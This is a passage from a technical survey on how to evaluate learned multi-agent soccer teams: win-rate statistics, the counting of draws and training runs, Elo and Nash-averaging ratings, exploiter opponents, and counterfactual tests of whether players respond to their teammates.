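Besides the random team and the ball-chasers described earlier, Smit wrote a stronger scripted opponent for the fast 11-a-side simulator. Its attackers also chase the ball, while its defenders form a semicircle around their own goal and clear the ball to the side when it comes near.

Smit trained the learned team only by self-play and tested it against the scripted teams during training. On average it drew level with the ball-chasers after 18 hours and with the attackers and defenders after 31 hours. After 55 hours, it averaged 0.80 against the ball-chasers and 0.71 against the attackers and defenders over 500 games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The team trained with only four players on the pitch scored 0.65 and 0.59 against the same opponents. These figures come from each team's best training run, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

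These opponents are much simpler than HELIOS-base. Neither the ball-chasers nor the attackers look for a pass, and the team of attackers and defenders drew many of its games against itself because it defends better than it attacks. Players in this simulator can move through one another, and the ball bounces off the sidelines. The results are good evidence that self-play in the full game can produce steady improvement, which was Smit's purpose, but they don't show how the team would do against an opponent that plans its passes.

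Smit then trained a team with the same method in RoboCup 2D, against ball-chasers that followed the same plan. After a week the team was still improving slowly, but it lost almost every game, with an average result below 0.1, compared with 0.80 in Smit's own simulator. Much of this difference is due to the simulator. With the players' networks running, RoboCup 2D was 14 times slower than Smit's simulator, so a week of training provided about as much experience as 12 hours in Smit's simulator, where the team needed 18 hours to draw level with the ball-chasers. Smit also found that players had to act more precisely in RoboCup 2D to score consistently.

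### The built-in team in Google Research Football

Google Research Football has a built-in scripted team with several difficulty levels. The game is easier to learn than RoboCup 2D with basic commands, because players choose ready-made actions and need not learn how to kick. TiZero, published by Lin and colleagues in 2023, set the standard there at the time. As Li and colleagues describe it, TiZero trained networks with memory by self-play in several stages of increasing difficulty, but its video-game actions do not transfer to real robots. Later work has instead compared learned teams with one another. *Policy Gradient Steering*, discussed earlier, examines teams from this simulator that had learned different styles. A strong team beats the built-in opponent whatever its style, so those matches reveal little about style.

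### Why the results do not contradict each other

The main conditions of the matches against HELIOS and the ball-chasers were:

| | Li and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Smit, own simulator | Smit, RoboCup 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players per side | 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Opponent in the test | HELIOS, through an interface | HELIOS-base | Ball-chasers | Ball-chasers |
| Opponent in training | Own earlier policies | HELIOS-base | Slowly changing copy | Slowly changing copy |
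| Actions | Walking and kicking velocities | Menu or basic commands | Continuous movements | Continuous movements |
| Training | About 21 hours, thousands of parallel games | 30 million steps | 55 hours | 7 days |
| Result | Won 66.8% | At best −12.71 goals per match | 0.80 | Below 0.1 |

Differences in match length and scoring exaggerate the gap between the first two results, but explain only a small part of it. A match that ends with the first goal can be lost by only one goal, whereas a team can concede many in a five-minute match. The IPPO players conceded about once every 24 seconds and almost never scored. If goals came at that rate regardless of what had happened before, they would have conceded in about 72 per cent of 30-second games, and would have done far worse than MARLadona under MARLadona's rules.

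The games themselves were very different. Only 4.2 per cent of MARLadona's games against HELIOS ended without a goal. If goals came at a constant rate $\lambda$ per second, the share of goalless games would be

$$e^{-30\lambda}=0.042,$$

which gives $\lambda\approx 0.106$, or about 32 goals in five minutes. Two HELIOS-base teams in RoboCup 2D scored fewer than one goal in the same time. The three-a-side games were thus more than thirty times as open. Some of that is because they started with the ball near one side's players and some because there were fewer defenders. The organised defence that makes HELIOS-base hard to beat with eleven players had little chance to matter.

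Training opponents probably mattered a great deal too. MARLadona's players began on easier pitches, with rewards for reaching the ball, and then faced earlier versions of themselves, which were seldom much better than they were. The learners in RoboCup 2D faced the complete HELIOS-base team from their first match and hardly ever scored. Such an opponent is useful for measuring a team but may be bad for training one. Qin and colleagues plan to add self-play and pools of different opponents, which their software does not yet support.

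The amount of training may also be decisive. Thirty million steps are about 35 days of simulated play, while the humanoid players of 2021 trained for about 76 simulated years in two-a-side games. Qin and colleagues present their results as first baselines, not as the best that learning can do in their simulator. They also note that longer training against one opponent could make the players fit that opponent too closely.

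Because many conditions changed at once, these studies cannot show which one mattered most. It would help to have MARLadona's policy play HELIOS-base in RoboCup 2D, first three a side and then eleven. The learned players would then be the ones in an unfamiliar simulator, and they would probably win much less often than 66.8 per cent of the time, since they drift when the opponents have the ball and crowd together when their team is larger.

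## What a win rate leaves undecided

Li and colleagues would probably not get exactly the same 66.8 per cent win rate if they repeated their matches against HELIOS with the same players. The figure depends partly on luck, on how draws are counted and on where the ball starts. A team trained afresh by the same method might do much better or worse. Even a perfectly measured win rate would not show whether the players cooperate, because a team can also win through one player's good dribbling.

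### How many games

Li and colleagues tested their players over 600 seconds of simulated play, which they describe as "6~20 game sets" without defining a set. A game lasts at most 30 seconds, so 600 seconds contain at least 20 games, or at least 60 in total if each of the three starting positions got 600 seconds. Most games against HELIOS ended much sooner. At the scoring rate estimated earlier, an average game would last about 9 seconds, which gives roughly 200 games across the three positions. The total could also be in the thousands, since Isaac Gym simulates many games at once and a "set" may be a batch of them.

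The reported win rate of 66.8 per cent gives a small clue to the number of games played. It cannot have come from 60 games, because 40 wins would be 66.7 per cent and 41 would be 68.3. If equal numbers of games were played from the three positions, the total was at least 546, but it could be far smaller if the numbers were unequal.

If a team wins a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent games, the usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for its true win rate is

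$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If one repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For 66.8 per cent, they are:

| Games | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 60 | 55% to 79% |
| 200 | 60% to 73% |
| 1,000 | 64% to 70% |
| 10,000 | 66% to 68% |

Even with 60 games, the interval stays above one half, so the learners were very probably the better side under these conditions. Comparing two learned teams takes many more games. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each team needs about

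$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

games. Separating 66.8 per cent from 60 per cent takes about 780 games per team, and halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number.

The simple interval fails for small samples and extreme results. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a robot that plays a physical board game and won one of ten games against a recreational human player. The simple formula gives an interval from −9 to 29 per cent. The Wilson interval, which *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses for an underwater robot, avoids impossible values:

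$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

It gives 2 to 40 per cent for the board-game robot.

Simulated games are quick to run, so researchers can play enough of them to nearly eliminate sampling error. In *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026), programs for the card game Schnapsen played 10,000 games against each opponent. With that many games, the difference between a 51 per cent win rate and an even match is statistically significant, although few people would care about it.

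The formulas also assume that the games are independent. The scripted programs in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) are mostly deterministic, so they often replayed exactly the same game. In 191 of 520 sets of repeated games, the researchers counted all the repeats as one game. MARLadona's test avoids this problem by using random starting positions. Qin and colleagues turned off the noise in the players' actions and always took the most probable action, so their 50 matches per seed may have contained less information than 50 independent ones.

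### What counts as a win

A game without a goal is neither a win nor a loss, and researchers treat it in different ways. The same MARLadona results give:

| Opponent | Wins among all games | Draws as half a win | Wins among decided games |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELIOS | 66.8% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Scripted bot | about 80% | about 88% | about 95% |

How draws are counted hardly matters against HELIOS, where only 4.2 per cent of games were drawn, but it changes the figure for the bot by 15 points. It can also reverse a ranking. Suppose team A wins 60 per cent of its games and loses 40, while team B wins 50, draws 40 and loses 10. A has the higher win rate, but B is ahead if draws count as half a win. Smit counts them this way, as does *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests each program in 1,024 matches against one fixed opponent.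 Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing wins, draws and losses separately, as Li and colleagues do.

The starting position of the ball matters more. Suppose the learners win 85 per cent of games when the ball starts near them, 67 per cent when it starts in the centre and 48.4 per cent when it starts near the opponents. These invented rates average 66.8 per cent. If each position gets 600 seconds of play, and games last 6 seconds when the ball starts near the learners and 12 seconds otherwise, the test contains 100 games from the first position and 50 from each of the others. Pooling all 200 games gives the same players a win rate of 71.4 per cent. Li and colleagues average over the positions, but a reader who wants to compare another team with theirs would need the win rate for each one.

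### Training runs

More games give a better estimate of how good one team is. Researchers usually also want to know how good a training method is, and teams that differ only in their training seed can differ widely in skill. Li and colleagues report neither the number of training runs nor how much the resulting teams differed.

If a method's true win rate varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and researchers test $S$ runs over $G$ games each, the standard error of the average is about

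$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{SG}}$$

Suppose the true win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 percentage points. Testing one run over 1,000 games gives a standard error of 10.1 points, and testing it over 10,000 games lowers this only to 10.0. Testing ten runs over 100 games each gives 3.5 points with the same 1,000 games in total. The extra runs need more training, however, which took about 21 hours per run for MARLadona.

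Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that results from a few training runs can be badly misleading. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a paper with only that many would have reported. The median scores varied so much between groups that DER may well be better than OTR or worse, whichever had the higher published score. Reliable medians would have required 50 to 100 runs. Fixing the random seeds does not help, because it doesn't show how the method would do with other seeds.

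Since few groups can complete 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single figures. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, and a curve of the share of runs that exceed each score. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median, but it can hide failures. If six of eight runs score in 85 per cent of attacks and two never score, the interquartile mean is 85 per cent and the ordinary mean is 64 per cent, while the curve would show the two failures.

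Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative learning and found no proper measure of uncertainty in a third of them. They propose a default of ten training runs, with 32 test games every 10,000 steps and 95 per cent confidence intervals. The best version from training then plays 320 more games, because luck probably inflated the win rate that got it selected. If ten saved versions all have a true win rate of 60 per cent and each plays 32 games, the highest measured win rate will be about 73 per cent on average.

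A year later, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues checked 29 newer papers for *How much can change in a year?* (2023) and found little improvement. The share that showed the spread of their results had fallen from 33.8 to 31 per cent. Atif, Atif and colleagues also fault the 2022 protocol for comparing methods only with each other, not with random play. Two methods can differ significantly even when neither has learned much.

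*CRAX* (2026), which trained each of several methods 20 times on eight robot tasks, gives a better idea of how many runs are enough. The half-width of the 95 per cent interval was about 90 per cent of the average score with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, however, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. Close agreement between three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

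*How Much, Then Where* (2026) also offers a sensible way to combine games and runs. It estimates uncertainty by redrawing training runs at random, with repeats allowed, and then redrawing test items within each run. This treats the run as the main unit, so testing the same trained system more often cannot create false precision.

For teams that either learn the task or fail completely, an average may be the wrong summary. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) instead estimates the probability that a new training run will succeed, using the Wilson interval over 50 runs. If all 50 succeed, the interval is 92.9 to 100 per cent. For QMIX in the "Support Option" attacks, where one of three runs learned to score, the same calculation gives an interval of 6 to 79 per cent. If all three had succeeded, the lower limit would have been only 44 per cent.

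### One opponent

A win rate also depends on the opponent, and a weak opponent makes strong teams look alike. The strategy-game study mentioned above rates players on a scale on which a lead of one unit means a 73 per cent chance of winning. Suppose two learned teams are 3 and 4 units stronger than a scripted opponent. They beat it 95 and 98 per cent of the time, and detecting the difference takes about 570 games each. Against an opponent halfway between them, they win 38 and 62 per cent, and about 60 games are enough. In the study itself, the learned program's perfect scores all came against the weaker half of its opponents, and its two versions differed only against stronger ones. (The scale assumes that strength is a single number, which non-transitive results contradict.)

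Win rates also fail to distinguish between teams when the opponent is far too strong. Qin and colleagues' players almost certainly won none of their full matches against HELIOS-base, so their win rates would all have been zero. The average goal difference still separated IPPO from random play.

For soccer, a curve of results against opponents of different strength would be more useful than a single figure. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits such a curve to 1,069 games that its program played against people in an online strategy game. It estimates that the program beats an opponent rated 109 about 68 per cent of the time and would win half its games against one rated 132, with an interval from 120 to 151. Using only the 488 games against players rated 90 or above, the rating at which it would win half its games becomes 123, with an interval from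 108 to 217. The top of the scale remains uncertain because few games were played there.

A team can also become good at beating one opponent and little else. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two versions of the same program, one that trained partly by self-play and one that trained only against a fixed baseline. Over 20 matches, the second version beat the baseline 14.5 goals to 0.1 on average. It lost to the self-play version 14.3 to 0.7, a weakness that the matches against the baseline did not reveal.

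Training against the test opponent is not always an advantage, even against that opponent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that self-play produced better results in the card game Big 2 than training only against a scripted player called Smart, even when Smart was the test opponent. The paper attributes this to Smart repeatedly steering games into the same few situations, which gave the learner too little experience of others.

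The problem has a longer history in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular benchmark in which learned units fight scripted ones. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rates on most of its common maps were at or near 100 per cent. The opponent was supposedly the game's built-in program on a "very difficult" setting, but when *SMAClite* (2023) changed the difficulty and kept the random numbers fixed, the enemy units behaved identically every time. They apparently follow a single order from the map file, to advance on a given point and attack. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) responded with opponents that switch between scripts.

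This objection applies less to MARLadona than to Qin and colleagues' players, who faced HELIOS-base in every training match, though so far those players have hardly learned to exploit anything. Smit's scripted defenders illustrate the risk. They always clear the ball to the side when it comes near, so a learned player could wait where the clearances land and shoot from there. This would raise the win rate and look like clever positioning, but the player would be responding to a rule in the opponent's program and could ignore its teammates.

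### Two teams with the same results

Suppose researchers have dealt with all of this and know the true win rate against a good range of opponents. Two invented teams have equally good defences, and each makes ten attacks per match. The first completes a pass into space in half of its attacks, and the receiver then scores 20 per cent of the time. The second has one excellent dribbler, who gets past the defence in a quarter of the attacks and then scores 40 per cent of the time, while the other players stay out of the way. Both teams therefore score from 10 per cent of their attacks.

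The two teams then have the same probability of every possible score. Call a full record of results $D$. Whatever $D$ contains,

$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{passing team})}{P(D\mid\text{dribbling team})}=1$$

By Bayes' rule, results multiply the odds between two hypotheses by this ratio. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so after a million matches, even though the confidence interval for the win rate would by then be extremely narrow. The goal difference would not help distinguish them either.

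A high win rate is still some evidence of team play. Cooperation often helps teams win, so it is probably more common among strong teams than weak ones. If half of all cooperating teams reached a certain win rate, but only 30 per cent of other teams did, then learning that a team had reached it would raise an even chance of cooperation to 62.5 per cent. Further matches can confirm that the team has that win rate, but they cannot raise the estimate past 62.5 per cent. Raising it further requires a different kind of observation, such as how the team's results change with a different teammate.

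The gap between scoring well and cooperating appears in other cooperative games. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined players trained with IPPO and MAPPO in 37 scenarios from benchmarks meant to require players to remember what they have seen and coordinate on partial information. Memory improved results in only 43 per cent of the scenarios. Players' actions were often linked, but frequently because they acted in step at the same moment, with little sign that one player was responding to what another had done before. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents that received no observations, and so could not react to a partner, still achieved respectable scores on some tasks.

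### What win rates are good for

Win rates have advantages over the measures of behaviour discussed earlier. They take little computing time. The 780 games per team calculated above amount to at most six and a half hours of simulated play, and a simulator that runs a thousand games in parallel can play them all in one batch. Win rates also let other groups compare their teams with a published one, if those groups copy the conditions as well as the opponent.

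Another advantage of the win rate is that a team cannot easily raise it with showy but useless play. Pass counts can be inflated this way, as they were when the team that chased the ball in a pack had an enormous number of changes of possession. Direct measures of coordination can also mislead, as with the predators that merely shared a habit of stepping to the right. Players trained to do well on such measures might pass constantly and lose.

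The players are trained to win, and winning is part of the definition of team play. But the win rate does not include a comparison with what the players' individual skills would have achieved.

A win rate can sometimes be evidence of cooperation, depending on the opponent. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that any team could reach against that opponent if its players ignored their teammates. If a learned team's whole confidence interval lies above $v$, this is evidence that its players cooperate in some way. An opponent could be scripted to make $v$ low, for example by always sending two defenders to the player with the ball and leaving another player unmarked. If $v$ were 20 per cent, then 40 wins in 60 games, with a Wilson interval from 54 to 77 per cent, would be strong evidence of cooperation, although 60 games are far too few to show which of two good teams is better. The cooperation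 might be narrow, such as one rehearsed pass to the unmarked player.

Nobody has published an estimate of $v$ for HELIOS. Li and colleagues could have started with their scripted bot, which never looks for a pass. They played it against their learners but report no games between it and HELIOS. If the bot had won 60 per cent of those games, the learners' 66.8 per cent would be very little evidence of team play. If it had won 10 per cent, their result would be more impressive but still not conclusive, because a skilful dribbler might do much better than the bot. Any estimate of $v$ has this weakness, since it comes from the best solo player built so far. Changing the task can remove the problem. Atif and Atif and their co-workers wrote a version of their predator-prey game in which a capture takes two predators, so a lone hunter gets nothing, but they have not yet run it.

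## Tournaments between learned teams

Researchers can have many learned teams play one another, so that they don't have to rely on one fixed opponent or write a good scripted team. A tournament between ten teams gives 45 average results, one for each pair. These are hard to turn into a rating for each team, because A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A.

### One rating for each team

Researchers usually summarise tournament results with Elo ratings, which Liu and colleagues also used in 2019 to decide which learners to copy during training. The formula given earlier converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning, so a 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance, whichever two teams are playing. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle where each team's predicted results add up to its actual results. Elo therefore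 reproduces a team's overall record in the pool, but it can be wrong about a particular pairing.

Because only the difference between two ratings matters, two results determine a third. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, its odds are 3 to 2. If B has the same odds against C, then A's odds against C must be 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can match a table of results exactly only if, for every three teams,

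$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}+\log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=0$$

Suppose team A beats team B 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 60 per cent of the time. Elo then predicts that A will beat C about 69 per cent of the time. If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, no set of Elo ratings fits all three results exactly, although A is still clearly the best team. If C instead beats A 60 per cent of the time, the results are non-transitive, meaning that they run in a circle. The three teams then get equal ratings, and Elo predicts an even match for every pair.

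Balduzzi and colleagues describe a real cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo using its value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version using its policy network, which suggests moves, in 70 per cent of games. The policy version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60 per cent of the time. The Elo ratings favoured the wrong program in two of these three pairings.

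*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo is often good at picking the stronger of two players from few matches, but may not rank a whole field consistently even when the true results contain no cycle.

### The tournament of 2019

Liu and colleagues trained ten teams of sphere players in different ways, on 25 billion frames each, and ran one million matches between them. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A.

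In the Elo ratings, however, B is first (1084.27), C is second (1068.85) and A is only fifth (1016.48). Liu and colleagues calculate from these ratings that B should beat A 62 per cent of the time, though the standard formula gives about 60 per cent for the printed figures. B actually won 40.3 per cent of those matches. Keeping only the four highest-rated teams would have removed A, the only one of the three that B struggles against.

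Cycles can also appear by chance. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of bluffing and voting. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full set contained none. The soccer tournament had many more matches for its number of teams. If the matches were spread evenly, each pair met about 22,000 times, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for each pair's win rate.

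How the percentages count draws is a bigger worry. If 30 per cent of the matches between A and B had been draws, A would have won 29.7 per cent and lost 40.3 per cent, making B the better side. The published percentages don't give enough information to rule this out, but the method Liu and colleagues used next does.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a way to summarise such a table. Imagine two managers who each choose a team to field without knowing the other's choice. Each may choose at random, with any probabilities. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing those probabilities, so no team in the pool beats the resulting mixture on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. A team's rating is its average result against this mixture:

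$$n_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the average margin of team $i$ over team $j$, and $p^*_j$ is the weight of team $j$ in the mixture. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of the margin, but the procedure is the same.)

In an invented example, A beats B by an average of 0.2 goals, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.3. In equilibrium, each team must have an average goal difference of zero against the mixture, since a manager would otherwise field a team with a positive difference more often. For A this means $0.2\,p_B=0.3\,p_C$, and for B it means $0.2\,p_A=0.4\,p_C$. The weights are therefore 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C.

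The last two columns of the table show what happens to a plain average over opponents if somebody enters two extra copies of B.

| Team | Against A | Against B | Against C | Nash weight | Plain average | Plain average with three Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.2 | −0.3 | 4/9 | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| B | −0.2 | | 0.4 | 3/9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.4 | | 2/9 | −0.05 | −0.225 |

B has the highest plain average at first. When the pool contains three copies of B, A leads because it beats B and now meets it more often, even though no team has improved. Under Nash averaging, the three copies split B's original weight of 3/9 equally, so each gets 1/9, and every rating stays at zero.

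Near-copies of a team can skew Elo ratings, as they do plain averages, and they are common in this field. For example, the 15 teams that Scott and colleagues rated came from only three training runs. Saving more copies from one run than another gives that run's style of play more influence over the ratings.

Weak teams can also distort a plain average. Suppose a fourth team loses to A by 0.9 and to B and C by 0.3. A then has the best plain average, 0.27, because it beats the weak team by the widest margin. The fourth team has a Nash weight of zero, so adding it does not change the other teams' Nash averages.

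In this example, Nash averaging gives A, B and C the same rating of zero, so the ratings do not determine a winner. A has the largest weight because the margin between B and C is the largest, so the weights do not rank the teams either.

The question about draws can be answered with the same arithmetic. Three teams can all have positive weights only if their margins form a cycle, with each team beating one of the others and losing to the other, or are all zero. If A beat both of the others, a manager would always field A. Liu and colleagues' calculation gave positive weights to A, B and C and zero to the other seven teams, so the results among those three were non-transitive.

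These three teams were the evaluation teams for the ablations described earlier, where Liu and colleagues weighted the goal difference against each team by its Nash weight. They later ran a tournament of 50,000 matches between newly trained teams, and its Elo leader had more mixed results against the three. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the new teams were less varied than the old ones.

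### Where Nash averaging is fragile

The equilibrium can jump when one result changes slightly. If C beats A by only 0.01 in the example, the weights are about 66 per cent for A, 2 per cent for B and 33 per cent for C, and all three ratings are still zero. If A instead beats C by 0.01, A beats both other teams and has all the weight. B's rating then falls from 0 to −0.2, although B's own results have not changed. In matches that end with the first goal, the standard error of a margin after 1,000 matches is about 0.03, so luck alone could cause this jump.

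Balduzzi and colleagues point out other limits. The method is only as good as the teams in the pool, and users can't choose the weights, though they may have good reasons to care about a particular opponent. It also judges teams against the hardest mixture of opponents in the pool, which may not be the best guide for choosing training opponents.

Multidimensional Elo, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, keeps more of the information in the table by giving each team a few extra numbers that describe which opponents it does unusually well or badly against. In the Go example, it picked the right favourite in all three pairings. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that these ratings can also be manipulated by adding copies of a team, and proposes treating evaluation as an election. In a soccer tournament, each opponent could act as a voter that ranks the teams by how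 well they did against it. A vote records only the order, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.9.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists Elo, voting and Nash averaging as the main options. The most relevant extension for soccer is *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Nash averaging assumes two opposing managers, which suits matches between whole teams. If a different manager chose each of the four players in a two-a-side match, the managers of teammates would want the same result. Such games can have many separate equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them.

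Marris and colleagues instead look for joint plans, which may involve chance, where no player gains by switching to another policy. Among these, they choose the plans where switching lowers players' results the most. A policy's rating is the average change in a player's result when it abandons the plan for that policy, so the best possible rating is zero. They prove that copies of a policy do not affect the ratings. The method could rate individual soccer players instead of teams, but a good rating would still only show that a player helps its side win.

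### Thirteen fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues evaluated their 2021 humanoids against 13 fixed opponents of varying skill and style. At regular intervals, each learner played 64 matches against this panel, and the group calculated an Elo rating from the results.

The group apparently used the same matches to rate the 16 learners in a population and to choose the top three whose ratings it published, which favours lucky players. If all 16 were equally good and won about half their matches, the top three would still be rated nearly 60 points too high on average.

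The panel also became too weak to challenge the best player, which decisively beat all 13 teams after about two weeks of the six-week training. Its rating then rose more slowly, which may be because the learners were improving more slowly or because the panel was no longer strong enough to show their progress.

The group used Nash averaging only during training, to decide which learners survived. A learner's score was its expected result against the Nash mixture of the current population. The maximum score was 0.5, and every learner in the mixture scored exactly that. In practice matches, however, learners faced opponents drawn evenly from the whole population.

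### Opponents trained to beat one team

Even a varied panel may miss a weakness that none of its members exploits. A more demanding test is to freeze the finished team and train a new opponent, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. Because the team no longer changes, the exploiter faces an ordinary single-player learning problem.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained exploiters against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play against random old versions of their opponents. The games included a penalty shootout and one in which a runner had to get past a blocker. The exploiters trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many as their victims.

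In both games, the exploiters never stood up. The exploiting blocker lay contorted on the ground and won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the exploiter, so the exploiter had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. But against a normal blocker, the runner that could not see its opponent lost 78 per cent of its games instead of 47. Which runner is better depends on the opponent, even in a game where skill seems easy to rank.

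The shootout result is less striking because even goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30 to 50 per cent of those games. Further training against the exploiter protected a victim from that exploiter, but Gleave and colleagues could then train a new exploiter that beat the victim by physically getting in the way.

Later studies use the exploiter's win rate as a standard measure, called exploitability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained exploiters against several kinds of two-player policy. Against policies trained with IPPO, the exploiters won 96 per cent of games on one side and 91 per cent on the other. Against policies trained against a league of opponents, they won 94 per cent on both sides. They won more than half their games against the policies from every method tested. So training against many opponents, as Su and colleagues did with their robots through fictitious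 self-play, does not guarantee a policy without exploitable weaknesses.

A failed exploiter is weaker evidence than a successful one. *VGC-Bench* (2025), which tests programs that play competitive Pokémon, notes that the highest win rate an exploiter reaches is only a lower bound on how exploitable its opponent is, since a better exploiter might have won more. An exploiter that starts from random play may never beat a strong opponent and so learn nothing. The benchmark therefore starts its exploiters from a policy trained by imitation, and it suggests several attempts if the first does not win every game.

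Researchers can also search for situations that expose a team's weaknesses, rather than opponents that do. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search for positions in which TiZero, the strong Google Research Football team mentioned earlier, blunders. In some of them it passes to a teammate who is clearly offside, or the player on the ball sprints back and forth pointlessly. Other policies, starting from the same positions, avoid the offside pass and score. TiZero's overall record would not reveal that it makes this mistake in team play.

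### The pool decides the winner

*VolleyBots* (2025), a simulator in which teams of drones play volleyball, compares these measures on the same teams. It uses four methods to train teams for three-a-side matches. Two of them use PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones, weighted equally in one method and by a Nash equilibrium in the other.

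| Training method | Exploitability (lower is better) | Average win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 25.8 | 0.59 | 1077 |
| Fictitious self-play | 38.9 | 0.52 | 906 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 49.5 | 0.28 | 750 |
| PSRO, Nash weights | 35.8 | 0.61 | 1268 |

PSRO with Nash weights has the best win rate and Elo rating, while self-play is the hardest to exploit. The self-play team is by itself the Nash equilibrium among the four teams, so none of the others beats it on average, even though the Elo ratings imply that the PSRO team should beat it about 75 per cent of the time. PSRO's higher rating presumably comes from beating the weaker teams more heavily than self-play does.

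The same study included a fifth team, which beat the self-play team in 69.5 per cent of 1,000 games. Its drones had learned separate skills such as passing, setting and attacking, and a hand-written rule decided which drone should use which skill. The equilibrium among the first four teams shows only that no other team in that group is better than the self-play team.

None of the four original teams had learned a team strategy more advanced than serving the ball, but a tournament between them still ranked one of them first. Elo ratings and Nash averaging don't take into account how a team won. If ten soccer teams each relied on a single dribbler, the best dribbler's team would probably have the highest Elo rating, and Nash averaging could give it all the weight.

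A cycle does not show cooperation either. A might beat B by passing around its defence or just by being faster, and speed might be of little use against C.

Researchers could learn more from an exploiter by looking at how it wins. Suppose it learns to send both defenders at the player with the ball, like the scripted opponent imagined earlier. If it keeps winning that way, the team it beats probably cannot use its free player, a weakness in team play that a rating would not show. This inference holds only if the exploiter wins by playing soccer, and not by lying on the ground in a position that confuses its opponents.

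## Testing whether a player's decisions depend on its teammates

Ratings and win rates sum up thousands of decisions by all the players, but researchers can also examine one decision at a time. They put a player in a scene, change only where its teammate stands, and check whether the player acts differently. If it does, it has taken its teammate into account, although it may only be keeping out of the way. A player that ignores its teammate acts the same way in both scenes, even if it wins many matches.

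### Moving the teammate in a frozen scene

Liu and colleagues introduced such a test in 2019 and called it counterfactual policy divergence. A policy produces a probability distribution over actions, so the test compares two distributions. The program takes a scene $s_b$ from a match and makes a copy $s_{b'}$ in which one object $b$, such as the ball or the teammate, is somewhere else. The divergence for that object is

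$$\mathrm{CPD}(\pi,b)=\mathbb{E}_{s_b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{b'}\mid s_b}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(s_{b'}))\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(s_b))\big)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is what the player observes in scene $s$, and $D_{KL}$ again measures how far apart two distributions are. The inner average is over new positions for the object, and the outer average is over scenes.

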